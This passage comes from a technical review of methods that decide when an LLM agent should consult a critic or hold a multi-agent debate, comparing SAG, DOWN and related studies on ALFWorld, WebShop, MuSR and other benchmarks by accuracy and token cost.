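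H = −(1 / ln n) · Σ q(a) ln q(a)

m = ln q(a₁) − ln q(a₂)

H is the normalised entropy, which runs from 0 when one action has all the probability to 1 when all the actions are equally likely. The margin m is small when the top two actions are nearly tied. SAG adds 1 to H if m is below 0.2, and consults the critic if the total exceeds 0.4. Adding 1 is enough to pass that threshold, so SAG consults the critic when the entropy is above 0.4 or when the top action is less than about 1.22 times as probable as the runner-up.

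| Action probabilities | Entropy | Margin | Total | Consult? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48, 0.46, 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 1.80 | Yes |
| 0.95, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.21 | 3.46 | 0.21 | No |
| 0.49, 0.47, and 18 actions sharing 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 1.32 | Yes |

The last row shows why SAG needs the flag. In a room full of cupboards and shelves, the agent has dozens of possible actions, and a tie between two of them looks fairly certain compared with a tie among 20.

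In one of Park and colleagues' examples, the agent has to put two pillows on a sofa. It carries the first pillow there and is then unsure what to do next, with an entropy of 0.20 and a margin of 0.06. SAG consults the critic, which suggests putting the pillow down before fetching the other one. In a shopping example, the agent needs a red T-shirt under $20 but favors one that costs $25. The top two actions are nearly tied, and the critic picks the $18 shirt.

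Both signals can also respond to doubt that doesn't matter. If a cloth could be in either of two closed cabinets, the agent may be unsure which to open, but neither choice is a mistake.

Averaging over tokens also makes the choice look closer than it is. Suppose two five-token actions differ only in the last token, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.90 and 0.05. The model is 18 times as likely to choose the first action as the second, but averaging reduces that ratio to about 1.8. The gate's probabilities therefore don't measure how likely the model is to choose each action, or how likely each action is to be right.

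### When advice is worth its cost

Park and colleagues justify the gate with the value of information, which is the expected improvement from learning something before acting. They approximate the value of a critic's advice as ρ · γ · P(error), so consulting the critic pays when

P(error) > c / (ργ)

P(error) is the chance that the agent's intended action is wrong, and c is the penalty for consulting the critic. ρ is the chance that the critic corrects a wrong action, and γ is the average gain from a correction. c and γ must be in the same units. Suppose the penalty for a call equals one percentage point of success (c = 0.01), the critic corrects half of all errors (ρ = 0.5), and each correction raises the chance of success by 20 points (γ = 0.2). Consulting the critic is then worthwhile when the chance of error is above 10%.

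This condition omits the harm a critic can do. If consulting were free, it would recommend a critic at every step, yet SAG with a critic at every step usually did slightly worse than SAG with a gate. Suppose the critic also replaces a right action with a wrong one with probability h, at an average loss of λ. The condition then becomes

P(error) > (c + hλ) / (ργ + hλ)

With h = 0.1 and λ = 0.2, the threshold in the example rises from 10% to 25%. Even a free critic would be worth consulting only when the chance of error was above 17%.

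Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, measured this harm over whole tasks. If p is the agent's failure rate without a critic, r the share of failing tasks that the critic rescues and d the share of successful tasks that it spoils, a critic helps only when

p > d / (r + d)

A small critic trained to predict failure did so well, ranking a step from a failing run as riskier than a step from a successful one about 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. Even with the best settings, one agent's success rate on HotpotQA fell from 64.0% to 38.5%, while two others stayed level or lost up to two points. In a pilot on ALFWorld, where an agent failed on about 89% of tasks, these interventions turned 12% of its failures into successes and 56% of its successes into failures. At those rates, intervening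 helps only when an agent fails on more than 82% of tasks. This agent did, and the critic raised its success rate by 2.8 points in the full test.

SAG gained far more on the same benchmark, probably because its critic suggests a better action, whereas Vasudev and colleagues' critic only signals that something is wrong. Their results still show that a critic that detects errors well doesn't necessarily give good advice. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes how likely a run is to fail from whether changing the agent's behaviour now would affect the outcome.

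The value-of-information argument also treats ρ as fixed, although a critic may be least able to help where the agent is most confused. This is a risk in SAG because its critic is normally the same model as the agent. *Brief Is Better* (2026) reports a related failure with agents that choose which software function to call. Using entropy to decide when the model should reason briefly before choosing a function gave 64.0% accuracy, the same as having it reason every time. Perfect decisions about when to reason would have given 74.0%. Entropy tended to be higher on the tasks where reasoning hurt, though the difference was not statistically significant.

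### SAG's results

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B as both agent and critic, on 134 ALFWorld tasks, 100 BabyAI-Text tasks and 200 WebShop tasks. In BabyAI-Text, the agent follows instructions such as "pick up the green key" in a grid of rooms. The table gives success rates, with thousands of tokens per task in brackets.

| Agent | ALFWorld | BabyAI-Text | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, no critic | 24.6% (55) | 36.0% (55) | 11.0% (12) |
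| Debate before every action | 31.3% (389) | 52.0% (441) | 20.0% (90) |
| LAC, an older agent with a critic at every step | 61.2% (339) | 47.0% (436) | 25.0% (82) |
| SAG with a critic at every step | 74.8% (273) | 69.6% (377) | 33.2% (57) |
| SAG | 78.3% (56) | 70.0% (78) | 37.0% (9) |

In the last two rows, the gated version completes about five more tasks than the always-on critic on ALFWorld, eight more on WebShop and less than one more on BabyAI-Text. Any of these differences could be due to chance. However, Park and colleagues repeated the comparison with four model sizes, and the gated version did better in 11 of the 12 cases. The exception was the largest model on BabyAI-Text, where the always-on critic's figures are identical to those for ALFWorld and may be a copying error. The gate helped most with the smallest model, by about 8 to 10 points on each benchmark, presumably because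 a weak critic gives more bad advice.

The saving in tokens is much larger than any of these differences. On ALFWorld, SAG consulted its critic 2.6 times per task, compared with 14.7 times without the gate. Each avoided call saved about 18,000 tokens, far more than one short critique should need. Park and colleagues explain that constant critiques keep adding redundant confirmations to the context, which makes later calls longer.

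In the debate method in the second row, several copies of the model discuss the next action. This improved on ReAct in all three columns, but with two other models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, it did worse than ReAct in five of six comparisons. Llama's success rate on ALFWorld was 51.5% with ReAct, 17.9% with debate and 63.0% with SAG. Debate also used more than 12 times as many tokens as ReAct there.

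### Separating the gate from the training

SAG also trains the agent as it works. After every ten successes, it fine-tunes the original model on the actions from all the successful tasks so far, including those the critic suggested. The rise from 24.6% to 78.3% on ALFWorld therefore combines the effects of the critic, the gate and the training.

Park and colleagues separated some of these effects by stopping training after 134 tasks and testing the agent with and without its gated critic. The "separate tasks" below are apparently 140 tasks not used in training.

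| Agent | Training tasks | Separate tasks | Critic calls per separate task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no critic | 24.6% | 25.7% | 0 |
| Trained, no critic | 45.7% | 43.4% | 0 |
| Untrained, gated critic | 72.3% | 70.7% | 2.85 |
| Trained, gated critic | 80.3% | 80.9% | 1.41 |

On the separate tasks, the gated critic added 45 points before any training. Training then added another ten points and halved the number of calls. Training depended on the critic. The same fine-tuning without one raised ALFWorld success only to 30.2%, because an agent that rarely succeeds has few successes to learn from.

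The gate's effect is harder to separate from the critic's. For SAG with a critic at every step on ALFWorld, Park and colleagues report a success rate of 62.0% in one experiment and 74.8% in another, without explaining the difference. Fine-tuning may explain it, since LAC scored 61.2% without the same fine-tuning and 74.2% with it. If so, the gate added about ten points for the agent without fine-tuning (72.3% against 62.0%) and 3.5 points for the fine-tuned one. Most of SAG's gain in success rate would then come from the critic, and most of its token savings from the gate.

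It is also unclear whether the two signals pick the right steps. Removing the entropy lowered success by 0.7 points (about one task), and removing the margin lowered it by 3.7 points (about five tasks). The experiments don't include a gate that consults the critic equally often but at random. Vasudev and colleagues ran that control with their own critic. Their agent scored 57.0% without interventions, 51.0% when the critic chose when to intervene, and 49.0% when the interventions came at random, so the timing hardly mattered.

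### Debate Only When Necessary

Eo and colleagues' system, DOWN, starts with one agent answering a question and giving its reasons. The agent's confidence is the average probability the model gave to the tokens it wrote. If the model's probabilities aren't available, DOWN prompts it for a confidence score instead. If the confidence is above a threshold, chosen from 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, DOWN returns the answer. Otherwise two more agents answer, and all three revise their answers after reading the others' responses and confidence scores. A vote or a judge then decides the final answer.

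With a vote, a question takes one call if DOWN skips the debate and six if it doesn't. The table averages results for five models. MuSR consists of stories, such as murder mysteries, that require several steps of reasoning, and StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that don't state the reasoning steps needed to answer them.

| Method | MuSR accuracy | Calls | StrategyQA accuracy | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
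| One answer | 52.8% | 1 | 75.1% | 1 |
| Debate on every question | 53.3% | 6 | 76.0% | 6 |
| DOWN with a vote | 54.7% | 1.42 | 76.1% | 2.26 |

DOWN saves 76% of a full debate's calls on MuSR and 62% on StrategyQA, with no loss of accuracy on average.

The gains over a single answer are less convincing. With Llama-3.3-70B, DOWN averaged 1.07 calls on StrategyQA, so it debated only about three of the 229 questions, yet it answered five more correctly than the single agent did. On MuSR, it debated about three of 756 questions and answered about 11 more correctly. Three debates can't correct that many answers, so some of the improvement must come from another difference, perhaps in the prompt for the first answer.

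In an ablation with Llama-3.1-8B on StrategyQA, the first answers alone and a debate on every question both got 162 of 229 right, and DOWN got 163. Raising DOWN's threshold by 0.1 gave 164, and lowering it gave 160. Fan, Yoon and Ji (2025) also object in *iMAD* that the threshold is tuned on part of the evaluation data, which makes DOWN's results look slightly better than they should.

Eo and colleagues also added the gate to two existing debate systems and tested each with two large models. Compared with debating every question, the gated systems answered two, seven and seven more questions correctly in three of the four cases and one fewer in the fourth, while skipping 46% to 69% of the debates.

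A gate can prevent a debate from replacing a right answer with a wrong one. In one example, the question was whether 100,000 "lolcats" (captioned pictures of cats) would fit on a first-generation iPhone. At 100 kilobytes each, they would take up about 10 gigabytes, and the largest model had 16. An opposing debate started with the right answer, but one debater objected that the operating system and apps also need space, and the moderator changed the verdict to no. DOWN also started with the right answer and kept it, because its confidence of 0.95 was high enough to skip the debate.

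### Gating as a remedy for over-caution

*From Argument Components to Graphs* (Baba and Chudziak, 2026) provides more direct evidence, from a debate with a proponent, an opponent and a judge. The system classifies whether one passage of an essay supports another, attacks it or does neither. A first model assigns a probability to each label, and the system holds a debate only if the highest probability is 0.70 or lower.

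| Pairs of passages | Number | Labels corrected | Labels spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain, debated with the gate | 332 | 84 | 48 |
| Confident, skipped with the gate | 2,075 | 165 | 188 |
| All | 2,407 | 249 | 236 |

The middle row is the last row minus the first. Debating the confident cases worsened slightly more labels than it improved, so skipping them raised the net gain from 13 labels to 36. But 36% of the label changes in the remaining debates were still for the worse. Baba and Chudziak picked the threshold after seeing results on the same data, and the judge was a stronger model than the one that gave the first label, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere.

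Gating changes which cases reach the critic but not how the critic treats them. In Vasudev and colleagues' terms, it raises p among those cases and has no direct effect on r or d. In the illustrative example from the discussion of over-caution, debate cuts missed faults from 40% to 25% but raises false alarms from 5% to 12%. The table uses these rates to show how much gating could help. It gives the expected errors per 100 states, assuming the rates are the same for states the gate selects and states it doesn't.

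| Evaluator | Hard task, 60 faulty states | Easy task, 10 faulty states |
|---|---|---|
| Single evaluator | 26.0 | 8.5 |
| Debate on every state | 19.8 | 13.3 |
| Gate that selects 80% of faulty and 20% of good states | 19.4 | 8.6 |
| Gate that selects 40% of faulty and 20% of good states | 23.0 | 9.2 |

A good gate keeps all of debate's benefit on the hard task and removes nearly all of the harm on the easy one, but a gate that misses most faults loses about half the benefit. The false-alarm rate is 12% in every debate.

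The more often a model is confidently wrong, the more errors a real gate misses. Park and colleagues recorded 178 states from BabyAI-Text and compared the agent's preferred action in each with that of a program that plans its way through the grid. The two disagreed on 45.5% of states in the quarter with the highest gate scores and 17.8% in the quarter with the lowest. A gate that consulted the critic only on the upper half would have missed 18 of the 52 disagreements, about a third, and called the critic on many steps where the agent already agreed with the program. These figures overstate the agent's errors, because the program's choice isn't always the only good one.

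Other models are also often sure of wrong answers. In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) found that maths answers given with at least 0.99 confidence were right only 85.5% of the time. In one run on the same problems, their gated debate got 87.2% right, compared with 80.0% for a single agent, and used about one and a half times as many tokens. But to prove that gating helps, they assume that debate does no harm when none of the other agents has the right answer, which is the case where over-caution would do damage.

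Judgements about long tasks may be worse. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) had coding agents estimate the chance that a finished repair was correct. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates averaged 73%, but the true success rate was 35%. Telling the reviewers to look for faults lowered the share of failed repairs that were confidently judged successful from 72% to 45%. Adversarial criticism helps with overconfidence, but a gate that relies on the agent's confidence would often fail to trigger it.

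A better gate might predict whether debate will correct a wrong answer, not just measure confidence. Fan and colleagues tried this with a small classifier that uses 41 features of an answer and its self-critique, including hedging words. On one set of school maths problems, debate corrected 19.1% of the answers and spoiled 14.0%, raising accuracy from 71.3% to 76.4%. A perfect gate, which would allow every correction and prevent every spoiled answer, would have reached 90.4%.

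SAG's results don't show whether it reduces over-caution. It scored 85.1% on easy household tasks and 75.0% on hard ones, compared with 43.4% and 17.8% for ReAct, but Park and colleagues don't report the always-on critic's results separately for easy and hard tasks. The household critic can reply "continue" if it finds nothing wrong, unlike the negative debater in Yu and colleagues' web agent, but the shopping critic must nearly always name an action. It is unknown how often either critic overruled a good action.

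### Gating a debate inside tree search

No study appears to have tested a tree search that uses debate to score states only when needed. Yu and colleagues' web agent runs a debate on every state, which raised its token use by about a quarter compared with a single evaluator. DOWN runs debates only when needed, but on finished answers.

Selective critic calls and debate scoring would be easy to combine. When a single evaluator samples 20 scores for a state, the spread of those scores measures its uncertainty. The search could accept the average when the scores agree and hold a debate when they don't. The spread is a better signal than SAG's, because an agent can be unsure which of two good actions to take from a state that is clearly on track. If the 20 samples count as one call and a debate counts as three, this method uses fewer calls than debating every state as long as it debates fewer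 than two-thirds of them.

But this gate would fail on the Toyota page from the earlier examples. If all 20 samples overlook that the page lists the newest ads first, they agree, so the search skips the debate that might have exposed the mistake. Debating a small random share of the confident states would catch a few such errors and show how common they are.

Gating can also distort the ranking of states, a problem that doesn't arise when an agent gates its own actions. If debate lowered every state's score equally, the ranking wouldn't change, but with a gate only the doubtful states would drop. If debate lowered scores by 0.25, a state at 0.70 would fall to 0.45, behind an undebated sibling at 0.50, even if the debate had revealed no flaw. The search could avoid this by debating a doubtful state together with the states closest to it in score, or by measuring the average shift that debate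 causes and correcting for it.
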